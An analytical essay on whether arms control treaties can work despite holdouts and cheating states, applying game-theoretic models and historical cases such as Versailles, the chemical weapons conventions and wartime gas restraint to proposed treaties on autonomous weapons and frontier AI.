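# Whether arms control works when some states refuse or cheat, and what that means for AI treaties

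## The objection, the reply and what non-universal compliance means

Arms control is the restriction of weapons by agreement between states. No higher authority can impose such an agreement on states, so a treaty binds only its parties, the states that have consented to it, normally by ratifying or acceding. Other states can stay out. A party can violate the treaty, and most arms treaties also allow it to withdraw lawfully. Governments and campaigners now propose treaties on autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without further human intervention, and on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Both proposals face the long-standing objection that the states that most need restraining will ignore the treaty, so it will be useless or will bind only honest states.

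In the debate over AI, the objection goes back at least to 2015. That July, a group of AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Sam Wallace answered in August with an essay whose title called the proposed ban unrealistic and dangerous. If nobody can make the other side keep a ban, the ban is unrealistic, and it becomes dangerous if one's own side keeps it anyway.

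Christopher Ford, then a US Assistant Secretary of State, gave the fullest official statement of the objection in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020). Ford thought that some scrupulous governments would feel bound by a ban even without verification (the inspections, declarations and other means by which states check that others comply), just as the United States keeps to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a verification protocol. Others would sign and disregard the ban, or decline to join. Public pressure would not correct this imbalance, because campaigners have the least influence over China and Russia, the governments that worried Ford most. On this view, a successful campaign for a ban would come close to disarming only the democracies.

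Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose AI treaties in general. They argue that China favours international rules partly because it means to break them and expects American law to make Americans comply. They also argue that China is behind, so it benefits from anything that slows the leader. They cite Germany under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union under nuclear arms control as precedents, and put the likelihood that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

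People with more power over the outcome have said similar things. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that if every company in the democracies stopped by agreement, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", and that no meaningful enforcement mechanism existed to prevent it. In September President Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). His objection was that restraint would hurt the country in the lead, and it would apply even if China kept its side of an agreement.

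Both positions have since changed. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for slower growth in AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes coordinating with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, as the third step of its plan, and acknowledges that verification is difficult. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's own record of the meeting adds little detail. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of this is a treaty, and Ford expected only the scrupulous to honour a bare promise of this sort. But it is evidence against treating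 a rival's refusal, or one's own, as permanent.

### Three claims in one

The objection runs together three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

1. Rivals will refuse to join, or will join and cheat.
2. A treaty that rivals ignore changes nothing.
3. States that comply end up worse off than they would be without the treaty.

The prediction that rivals will refuse or cheat has good support. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only about a third of the countries at a 2026 summit on military AI agreed to a declaration on its use in war, and that both the United States and China opted out. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma" because governments want responsible limits but do not want to limit themselves while adversaries move ahead. Even more states would probably hesitate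 over a ban.

A treaty can still limit a government that secretly breaks it, because the government has to keep its programme small enough to hide. How small depends on what others can see. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that an AI research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that violates it, and that AI has nothing like a warship's tonnage for inspectors to measure. If that is right, a government that cheats would hardly have to shrink its programme.

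Whether compliance leaves a state worse off depends on what the weapon can do to a state that lacks it. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conn (2018) set out the position of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for a ban on such weapons. Conn doubted that a major military power would ever need autonomous weapons to counter autonomous weapons, since defensive systems and the nuclear deterrent would be enough. Dodge and Hochberg think the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, and Amodei likewise argued that defences against powerful AI will require comparably powerful AI. These views are compatible, since Conn's concerns a type of weapon and the others concern a general capability. Together they suggest that honest compliance could do a state little harm in the case of autonomous weapons but could be disastrous in the case of frontier AI.

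The claims that a treaty is useless and that it is harmful are also in some tension. A treaty can hurt the states that comply only if it changes their behaviour, so the objector has to argue that it constrains them but barely constrains the others. Ford's scrupulous governments and Dodge and Hochberg's American courts are reasons to expect that difference. Dodge and Hochberg add that a party that obeys a ban stops learning about the weapon, while a cheat goes on learning. But a ban takes little away from an honest state that had no plans for the weapon. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said the Pentagon had no intention of pursuing lethal autonomous weapons. The AI researcher Stuart Russell thought this made American opposition to treaty talks "military suicide". In Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban ‘Killer Robots’?* Russell asked, in effect, why a country that will not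 build a weapon should leave its adversaries free to build it.

A different and stronger claim is that the weapon is inevitable whatever anyone does. If that were true, a treaty would fail even if every government sincerely wanted it and none cheated. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* said in 2024 that mass adoption of such weapons "now appears inevitable", and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the invention of the transistor probably made powerful AI inevitable. Few people who talk this way hold the claim in full. In the same essay, Amodei wanted to deny autocracies chips to slow them by a few years. Dodge and Hochberg also want strict export controls, and think good policy could make the West's hold on key inputs last closer to ten years than five. So they accept that governments can alter who gets the technology and when, but object to doing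 it by treaty.

### The reply

Russell, Max Tegmark and Toby Walsh, who had helped to organise the open letter, responded to its critics in 2015. They argued that a ban needed to prevent an arms race among the major military powers, not make the weapons impossible to build. Without a ban, those powers' factories would make autonomous weapons so cheap and plentiful that everyone else would soon have them too.

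Two years later, in an interview with Crowder (2017), Russell made the case by comparison with chemical weapons. They are low technology, and anyone can find the recipes on the web. Even so, Russell said, nobody mass-produces them under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a government that makes and uses small amounts, as Syria did, faces a severe international response. He said, "The whole point is you keep large quantities off the market." Chemical companies help with this, because a company that receives an order for 500 tons of a precursor has to find out who the customer is. Russell wanted drone makers to have similar duties.

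Armies may have given up gas mostly because the wind makes it hard to control, an explanation that Breaking Defense also mentions. If so, the treaty deserves less of the credit and the comparison is weaker. Russell's point about quantity, however, does not depend on this comparison. Someone who wants a few dozen armed drones can use human pilots. Autonomy becomes necessary only at the scale of tens of thousands, and production on that scale is hard to conceal. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, similarly told Breaking Defense that a country might secretly build a few hundred lethal mini-drones but could not conceal the production of millions. The argument is weak for larger weapons such as tanks, and Scharre was much less hopeful about them. An inspector cannot tell from the outside whether an uncrewed tank needs human approval to fire,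 and its owner can change the software as soon as the inspector leaves.

Writing for the Future of Life Institute in 2018, Conn granted that some countries might secretly continue developing autonomous weapons after a ban. But Conn saw "a huge difference" between a world in which militaries develop the weapons openly and one in which they openly develop defences while a few run much smaller hidden programmes to build the weapons. A hidden programme cannot hold large exercises or sell abroad, and it has to keep its staff few and quiet. Its intended victims can work on countermeasures openly, since the ban Conn had in mind leaves these legal. Conn also argued that the fear of disadvantage is a reason for an agreement, because countries need one so that each can do without the weapons and not worry that its adversaries will gain by having them.

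Recent versions of the reply, which address frontier AI, have stricter requirements. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The two countries would not need to trust each other, but each would need enough confidence that the other was also constrained. Russell's argument could still hold if a rival cheated on a small scale, whereas Wagman's would fail if a rival evaded its brakes unnoticed. A formal model can specify exactly how much confidence is enough.

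### How compliance falls short

"They will ignore it" can describe four situations, and they do different damage.

A holdout is a state that has the weapon, or could have it, and stays outside the treaty. China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States have never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel land mines, as Computer Weekly points out. A holdout breaks no promise, and other states can see that it is outside the treaty before they decide whether to join.

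A state cheats when it secretly violates a treaty it has joined. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge covert programme in breach of it. The other parties get no warning when a state cheats, and the harm depends on how much the cheating state can build before they find out.

An open violation is a breach that the other parties know about. Germany's rearmament became an open violation of the Treaty of Versailles. Dodge and Hochberg stress that the other powers knew of the violations but lacked the political will to act, so better inspection would not have saved that treaty. Open and secret violations can be hard to tell apart. For years, the United States complained that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, while Russia denied it.

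Withdrawal is a party's lawful exit from a treaty, usually after a notice period. The United States left that same missile treaty in 2019 after giving the required six months' notice. Notice gives the remaining parties time to respond, which a state that cheats tries to avoid giving them.

The damage also depends on whether the treaty restricts acquisition, possession, numbers or use. Many treaties combine several of these. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, while the conventions on biological and chemical weapons forbid possessing them. The naval treaties between the world wars capped the tonnage of warships. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but let states stockpile it.

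A breach of a rule on use is usually visible on the battlefield without inspectors, but only after it has harmed people, and the rule lets states keep stocks ready in the meantime. A ban on possession removes those stocks, but a state that cheats could then be the only one with the weapon. A cap on numbers leaves every party with a legal force, so a small hidden surplus matters less. According to Breaking Defense, the ban on autonomous weapons that China endorsed in the late 2010s covered only use and still allowed research, development and production. The understanding that Bessent described in November 2026 is also a restriction on use, and would not limit how many AI weapons either country builds.

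### Compared with what?

An arms control treaty should be judged against what would have happened without it, rather than against perfect compliance. Suppose, hypothetically, that two rivals would each build a million armed mini-drones if nothing stopped them. They agree on a ban, which one keeps while the other hides 500 drones. The ban has been broken, but it still made a difference, because the cheat has 999,500 fewer drones than it would have had. Whether the honest state is worse off is a separate judgement. It now faces 500 drones with none of its own, plus whatever defences it has built openly. Without the ban, it would have faced a million drones with a million of its own. Most defence ministries would probably prefer to face the 500. The judgement could be different for frontier AI, because a cheat might be able to hide most of its effort and because, as Amodei warned, each generation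 of AI can help to build the next, so a modest secret lead may grow.

The same comparison can also show that a treaty everyone obeys achieved nothing. Work said the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons. If no military wanted them, every state could comply with a ban without changing what it did.

Germany's violations of the Versailles limits do not show that the limits were useless. That would require evidence that Germany would have been no stronger in the early 1930s without them, and showing that they did harm would require evidence that they led France and Britain to arm less than they otherwise would have. Ford and Russell both cite Syria's use of chemical weapons while it was a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ford treats it as evidence that unscrupulous governments do not feel bound, and Russell as evidence that a violator works on a small scale and suffers consequences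 for it. Ford is right that the convention did not prevent the attacks, but Russell's claim is about how many more there would have been without it. Historians cannot observe that number, so they have to estimate it from what governments planned before they signed, how they treated similar weapons that no treaty covered, and the reasons their officials gave one another in private for holding back.

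## When restraint pays even though a rival may cheat

The "prisoner's dilemma" that Brekelmans saw in talks on military AI comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the arms control version, each of two states either restrains itself or arms. The table shows the payoffs to one state in invented units, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

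| | Rival restrains itself | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **State arms** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A state gets more by arming whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival arms. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both arm and get 1, although both could have had 3. Mutual arming is an equilibrium because neither state can do better by changing course alone. A treaty that only records a promise does not change the payoffs, so a state that signs it should still arm. This objection to arms control is correct when states choose once and can never revisit the choice.

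States rarely face such a choice only once. In *The Possibility of Cooperation*, Taylor thought it obvious that the one-shot game had little to do with anything important in the real world. Rivals usually watch each other for decades, and each can respond next year to what the other does this year.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose the two states play the same game every year. Each values a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff today, a discount factor of d = 0.9. They sign a treaty, and each restrains itself until it catches the other cheating. Each year that a state cheats, its rival detects it with probability q. If the rival does, both states arm permanently.

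Mutual restraint for ever is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. Mutual arming for ever is worth 10. Exposure therefore costs a cheat 20, or 18 in today's terms, because the loss begins next year. Against this, a year of cheating brings 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. A state does better to comply if the expected loss, 18q, is at least 2, so q must be at least one in nine, or about 11%. In general:

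q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P))

The threshold is the same whether a state plans to cheat once or keep cheating until its rival finds out, because the gain and the risk are the same each year. It is low because a long programme has to escape detection many times. With an 11% chance of exposure each year, a ten-year programme has only about a 31% chance of staying secret.

The required chance of detection rises quickly with the value of being the only armed state. If T is 20 instead of 5, a year of cheating gains 17, and q has to be about 94%. At T = 21 detection has to be certain, and above that even certain detection is not enough. So the objection is right about a weapon that gives its sole owner a decisive advantage, because no later punishment outweighs what a cheat has already won. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) similarly concludes that if a large enough lead in AI would be lasting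 and decisive, the leader has no reason to join even an agreement that only gives each side warning of the other's work.

Impatience has a similar effect. A government that values next year's payoff at half of this year's, perhaps because it expects the treaty to collapse soon, would comply only if it were certain to be caught cheating, even at T = 5.

The limit of 21 also depends on how fast the honest state can respond. In this example, a cheat always gets a full year alone with the weapon. If the states could check and respond ten times as often, and never missed a violation, the treaty could survive a temptation of about 190. In the model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), two states can make a deal however great the temptation, provided that monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing else of military value. If a state can see at once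 that its rival has started to arm, it can respond exactly as it would have done without a treaty, so it loses nothing by signing. This result assumes that the treaty does not slow the honest state's response. If honest states close their laboratories and stop learning about the weapon, as Dodge and Hochberg fear, a cheat gets a head start that it would not have had without the treaty, and a large enough temptation could again break the treaty.

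### What an honest state risks

So far we have assumed that both states respond to incentives. But the rival may be a committed cheat, which will violate the treaty no matter what punishment it is threatened with. An honest state has to decide whether to join without knowing which kind of rival it faces.

Suppose cheating has a 50% chance of being detected each year. If the rival is honest, joining the treaty is worth 30. If the rival is a committed cheat, the honest state gets 0 a year until it detects the cheating and 1 a year afterwards, which is worth about 8.2 in all. Refusing the treaty means an arms race, which is worth 10. Joining therefore leaves the honest state 20 better off if the rival is honest and 1.8 worse off if the rival is a committed cheat, so joining has the higher expected payoff as long as the probability of a committed cheat is below about 0.92.

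This figure is surprisingly high, and it depends on S, the payoff to the only state that holds back. Suppose S is −10 a year instead of 0. A treaty with a committed cheat is then worth −10, which is 20 worse than an arms race, and the honest state should join only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to be honest. If S is −100 a year, it should refuse if it sees even a 10% chance that the rival is a committed cheat. The claim that a treaty harms the states that keep it is therefore strongest for weapons against which an unarmed state is helpless. If a conquered state can never rearm, even these calculations are too optimistic.

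Permitted defences help because they raise S. If a state can legally build jammers, interceptors and shelters, a rival's hidden weapons hurt it less. Raising S from −10 to 0 moves the acceptable risk from 50% back up to 92%. If defences are so good that facing the weapon unarmed is no worse than an arms race, the honest state loses nothing by joining, even if its rival is certain to cheat. Good defences also reduce T, because the cheat's secret weapons achieve less, so less detection is needed to deter cheating.

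Letting states keep some weapons can reduce the monitoring an agreement needs. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a technically proficient state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a few hidden bombs change the balance of power less when the state already has a hundred. But allowing some weapons can also make violations harder to spot. If a factory is allowed to build drones that intercept other drones, inspectors have to work out whether it is also building drones that attack people.

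### What these sums leave out

In the model, exposure always brings punishment, which was not the case under the Treaty of Versailles. Better satellites do not help a government that will not act on what they show. If a state responds to only half the violations it detects, the detection rate needed at T = 5 doubles to about 22%, and no rate is high enough once T passes 12.

It also assumes that nobody raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman note that deals are harder to sustain when false alarms are more likely, since a state may be punished even if it complies. In the example, a 5% yearly chance that a mistaken accusation ends the treaty raises the necessary detection rate from 11% to about 21%. The treaty is worth less to both sides because it may collapse anyway, so a state that cheats has less to lose.

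The two states in the example also have identical prospects, which real rivals seldom do. A state that expects to win an arms race may mind the race less. If mutual arming is worth 2.5 a year to the leader instead of 1, the leader will comply only if its chance of being caught cheating is at least 44% a year. If the leader values mutual arming as much as mutual restraint, no treaty of this kind can attract it. Trump had this kind of objection to cooperating with China, so better inspection would not answer it.

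The states in the example also don't have to settle what the treaty will limit or what each will concede to get it. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) gives these as reasons why talks may never begin. A government that seems eager for an agreement invites its rival to demand concessions on other issues. Russian officials, for instance, may prefer to keep arms control as a bargaining chip for negotiations over Ukraine, and some members of Congress would probably oppose any concession an American president made. Leaders may also fail to feel the danger of having no agreement. Weisiger observes that the danger of nuclear war became vivid only with the Cuban missile crisis, and that nothing comparable has happened since great-power relations worsened. In the model's terms, both governments may act as if P were higher than it is.

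### When neither side wants the race

Sometimes a state would rather not have the weapon if its rival also goes without. The weapon may be expensive or dangerous to its owner, or useful mainly against weapons of the same kind. Changing T from 5 to 2 in the original table represents this case. A state still arms if it expects its rival to arm, since 1 is better than 0, but it prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, since 3 is better than 2.

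Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both arm, and which one results depends on what each side expects the other to do. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) quotes an ice hockey player who thought it foolish not to wear a helmet but didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". The player added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind.

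Schelling distinguished two kinds of agreement. Some enforce themselves once everyone confidently expects them to hold, while others need coercion, an enforceable contract or a way to make each party's choice depend on the others'. A treaty can solve a stag hunt just by making restraint the expected behaviour, but in a prisoner's dilemma it also has to make cheating unprofitable. If Work was right about the Pentagon and rival militaries felt the same, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons would be closer to the hockey players' problem.

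Even in a stag hunt, two governments that would both prefer a world without the weapon could each build it out of caution. With T = 2 and S = 0, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an even chance that its rival will. If S is −10, it needs to be about 92% sure.

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed that a small doubt about a rival can make an arms race certain. In their model, each state knows its own inclination to arm but not the other's. Almost always, each would most like neither to arm, but there is a small chance that a state is determined to arm whatever happens. A state that is nearly indifferent about arming does so because its rival might be one of the determined ones. The rival foresees this and has more reason to arm, which gives slightly more relaxed states a reason to arm as well, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström called this a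 multiplier effect in a 2001 working version.

They also found that even talks that require no sacrifice and bind nobody can bring the probability of a race close to zero, if the chance of meeting a rival determined to arm is small enough. This outcome is possible but not guaranteed, because the states also have to settle into the right pattern of talking and believing. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss unverified declarations altogether. Ford's doubts about them are justified when a rival probably wants the weapon regardless, but carry less weight when both sides are arming mainly out of fear.

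Verification that catches cheating often enough turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the repeated dilemma with T = 5 and a 50% chance of detection, a state that expects its rival to comply does better by complying, which is worth 30, than by cheating until it is caught, which is worth about 17. If it expects its rival to cheat from the start, it still does better to arm (10) than to comply (8.2). Each state must therefore still believe that the other will comply.

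### How many states are enough

With more than two states, some can stay outside while the rest restrain themselves. Schelling asked how small a group could be and still gain from restraint if nobody else joined. He called this minimum size of a viable coalition k.

Suppose, for example, that restraint leaves a state 3 points worse off and every other state 1 point better off. In a group of four, each member gains 3 from its partners' restraint and loses 3 from its own, so it breaks even. In a group of five, each gains 4 and loses 3, for a net gain of 1. Five is therefore the smallest number of states that can gain from such a treaty, and they gain even if a hundred others go on arming as before.

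Outsiders do better still. They receive 5 from the five members and give up nothing. A member that leaves would receive 4 from the remaining members instead of its net gain of 1, so every member has a reason to leave. Whether it should leave depends on how the others would respond. If one of five leaves, the remaining four only break even. If they would then abandon the treaty, the state that left would get nothing and should have stayed. A larger membership makes the treaty more valuable but also makes leaving more tempting, because the threat to disband is less believable. If one of eight members left, the remaining seven would still gain 3 each.

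Adding members may not make restraint worthwhile if outsiders can undo what members achieve. Schelling compared two problems facing a fleet of whalers. If they want a lighthouse, they need only enough contributors to cover the cost, even if many others use the light without paying. But limiting their catch to conserve whales won't benefit them, however many take part, if enough other ships hunt without limit. A weapon that gives a single holdout a decisive advantage poses the same problem as conserving whales, and recruiting dozens more small states would not solve it.

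Schelling's simple case also treats all participants as interchangeable, but states differ. Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, points out that one large state may gain so much from restraint that carrying a disproportionate share of the burden is worthwhile. By the same reasoning, a treaty can have many members and still lack the one or two states whose weapons matter.

Zagare's own example has three states. If all hold back, each gets 1. If only the third arms, it gets 4/3 and the other two get 1/3 each. If all arm, each gets 0. Two states therefore gain from restraint even while the third arms, but either could double its payoff to 2/3 by arming too. Zagare's solution, which he takes from the political scientist Norman Schofield, is for the pair to offer the third state a share of their payoff if it joins them. Its joining raises the total payoff from 2 to 3, so the pair can give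 it 5/3, more than it got by arming, and still have 2/3 each, double their earlier payoff. Zagare sees something like this in the concessions that brought Japan into the naval limits of 1922. But somebody has to hold the pair together long enough to make the offer, and Zagare thinks the conditions for ending a multilateral arms race this way are generally quite restrictive.

Cooperation also fell as groups grew in a laboratory experiment reported in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025). Participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of different sizes, while the payoffs that determine whether cooperation can be an equilibrium stayed constant. The researchers attribute the decline to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. Students in a laboratory differ from governments, which have intelligence services, but the result suggests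 that a treaty among a few essential states may be easier to sustain than one that needs many of them to act together.

### Inspections that reveal too much

States rarely agree to enough monitoring to detect cheating, even though detection would solve much of the problem. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in. But an inspection that confirms a base holds no forbidden missiles may also show how to attack the base. Monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure one side without leaving the other vulnerable, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

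Their model resembles the repeated dilemma above, but arming takes time, costs money and may fail, and the monitoring state can also reward compliance with concessions on disputed issues. A potential cheat weighs what it would gain from successful arming against the chance of losing its share of what both save by avoiding a race, so an agreement needs a minimum level of monitoring. Unlike the repeated dilemma, the model also has a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to attack, or to build weapons against the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm and monitor each other.

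Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their most striking case. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow the regime, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials worrying that the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

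A government with no forbidden weapons can have strong reasons to keep inspectors out. The case therefore weakens the common inference in debates about treaties that a government which refuses inspection must be planning to cheat. Some that refuse may be, and Iraq had concealed a great deal in the early 1990s. Coe and Vaynman also argue that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this trade-off. That is harder to accept, because Washington was trying to remove Saddam and proof of disarmament might not have satisfied it.

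Democracies have made similar calculations. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how little it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France against German attack, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing in the guarantee if they saw how small the stocks were. Limits on large warships avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could count battleships without inspectors.

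A neutral body can ease the trade-off by inspecting on everyone's behalf and reporting only whether a state is complying. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, found that multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution about 47% of the time, while bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Mutual visits are harder to coordinate among hundreds of states than between two. But both sides have to trust the neutral body, and the CIA's use of the United Nations teams in Iraq shows why a government might not.

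Better sensors can also make it unnecessary for a state to admit inspectors, as satellites did for some Cold War missile limits. But Daley warns that AI used to spot forbidden activity in monitoring data can also combine harmless-looking records to infer secrets the treaty never covered. A state that fears this will release less data. Its rival will then be less certain that it is complying and will ask for more access. Better monitoring technology can therefore make agreement harder.

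### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

The trade-off is also more severe for some technologies than for others. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so the label "dual use" explains little on its own. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, ask how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. States need closer inspection when the uses are hard to tell apart, and that inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated.

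Long-range missiles in fixed silos suit arms control because they look different from civilian rockets on a launch pad and have few other uses. Nuclear material is harder to control, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military activity, so inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. States have accepted intrusive inspections there that they would refuse elsewhere.

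Arms control has the worst prospects when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and inspecting the building around it could expose a company's trade secrets. Talks on anti-satellite weapons met the same problem in the late 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States refused, but struggled to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. It later concluded that inspections close enough to verify a ban would reveal too much about its other satellites. Further talks in the 1980s also failed.

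Daley places the large computing clusters that train frontier AI between the missile silo and the fermenter. The clusters are visible because they are big, use a lot of power and depend on a concentrated supply of chips. But one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work, and a monitor checking its use could learn about all three. Autonomous weapons such as Scharre's uncrewed tank are hard to distinguish from permitted ones because the forbidden feature is software.

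### Agreement without trust

These obstacles make arms control rare, but not as rare as the objection suggests. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She asks why rivals sign them only at certain times, and why some agreements have intrusive inspections while others require little more than exchanging reports.

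Vaynman argues that doubt about a rival can help bring about a formal arms control agreement. A state that is confident its rival will hold back anyway needs only an informal understanding, without monitoring, while to one that is confident its rival will cheat, no agreement seems worth signing. A change of leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest in the rival state can make either less sure. The state that expected restraint then hedges by putting the understanding in writing, with light monitoring. The state that expected cheating may risk an agreement, but only with heavy monitoring. In Vaynman's account, neither has to believe that the rival's new leaders are reformers.

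The pessimist's choice fits the earlier numbers. Suppose a state loses 10 a year if it alone shows restraint, and it thinks its rival is 90% likely to be a committed cheat. It should refuse a treaty. Then the rival's government changes, and the estimate falls to 60%. If the yearly chance of detecting cheating is 50%, the state should still refuse, because it can accept at most a 50% risk that its rival is a committed cheat. If inspections raise the chance of detection to 90%, the acceptable risk rises to about 62%, and the state should sign, even though it still thinks its rival will probably cheat. Vaynman sees this kind of reasoning in the American and Soviet decisions to sign the 1987 missile treaty, when each government doubted the other's intentions but could no longer be sure that nothing had changed.

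## Fear of retaliation in kind: poison gas and submarines

Two states at war have few peaceful penalties left to threaten each other with, because trade has stopped, diplomats have left and inspectors cannot cross the front. That leaves reciprocity, in which each side holds back because it expects the other to answer a breach in kind. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that fear of enemy reprisal, rather than international disapproval, restrains armies in wartime.

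Fear of retaliation in kind can protect a rule if four conditions hold. Both sides must know what the rule forbids. The victim must be able to detect a violation and must have the means to reply in kind. The attacker must also expect to end up worse off once both sides are using the weapon. States can set the rule in a treaty, but the weapons that each side keeps ready are what deter violations.

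Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, models a war as a series of battles in which a violation raises a side's chance of winning but also adds to both sides' losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning a battle is worth 50 points more than losing it, and that gas raises the user's chance of winning by ten percentage points, which is worth 5 points. The user loses 1 point from handling the gas, so a side that uses gas alone gains 4. Its victim loses 5 points through its lower chance of winning and 3 through extra casualties, or 8 in all. If the victim replies with gas in the next battle, the effects on the chance of winning cancel out, and each side loses 4 points, 1 from handling gas and 3 from casualties. One such battle wipes out the first user's gain, and a second puts it behind. The threat to reply is believable because replying cuts the victim's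 loss in a battle from 8 to 4.

If the victim has no gas, the attacker gains 4 in every battle. If the attacker expects the next battle to end the war, it need not fear a reply. Morrow therefore expects violations either at the very start of a war, because a side that gains from them has no reason to wait, or late in the war from the winning side, whereas the more common view is that desperate losers break the rules.

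### The failure of the 1899 declaration

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. The agreement did not clearly cover this method, and Germany maintained that it was legal because a cylinder is not a projectile.

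The Allies also had no chlorine of their own ready. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army on the Western Front, warned that the enemy would copy the weapon and that the prevailing wind favoured the enemy. Fear of retaliation did not stop the high command from attacking. Britain retaliated with chlorine at Loos five months later. Retaliation made gas routine, and both sides went on to fire gas shells, which plainly broke the declaration. Morrow notes that French use of gas began with minor, local violations and became intense and centrally directed from the battle of Verdun in 1916.

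### The Geneva Protocol and the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gap by banning the use of gas released by any method, though states could still stockpile it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union were among the states that declared they would no longer be bound by the protocol if an enemy broke it. These reservations turned the protocol into a promise not to use gas first, and they gave each government a legal right to carry out the threat of retaliation that protected its own troops. Lena Trabucco, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, calls the reservations "hefty" and contrasts the protocol with the stronger convention that followed, but they suit a rule that depends on reciprocity.

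All the main powers entered the Second World War with poison gas or soon acquired it, and none used it on a significant scale against another that could retaliate in kind. But they did prepare to use it. In 1940 Britain planned to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if German troops landed. In 1943 German aircraft sank an American ship at Bari in Italy. It was carrying mustard bombs in case Germany used gas first, and the gas killed dozens of people. In July 1944 Winston Churchill dismissed moral objections and asked the military chiefs to study using gas on German cities. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate.

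Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than any poison gas the Allies had. In 1943 Hitler asked about using them, and the chemist Otto Ambros replied that the Allies probably had them too. Ambros was wrong, but his belief was enough to make retaliation seem likely. So a victim does not need the means to retaliate, as long as the attacker believes it has them.

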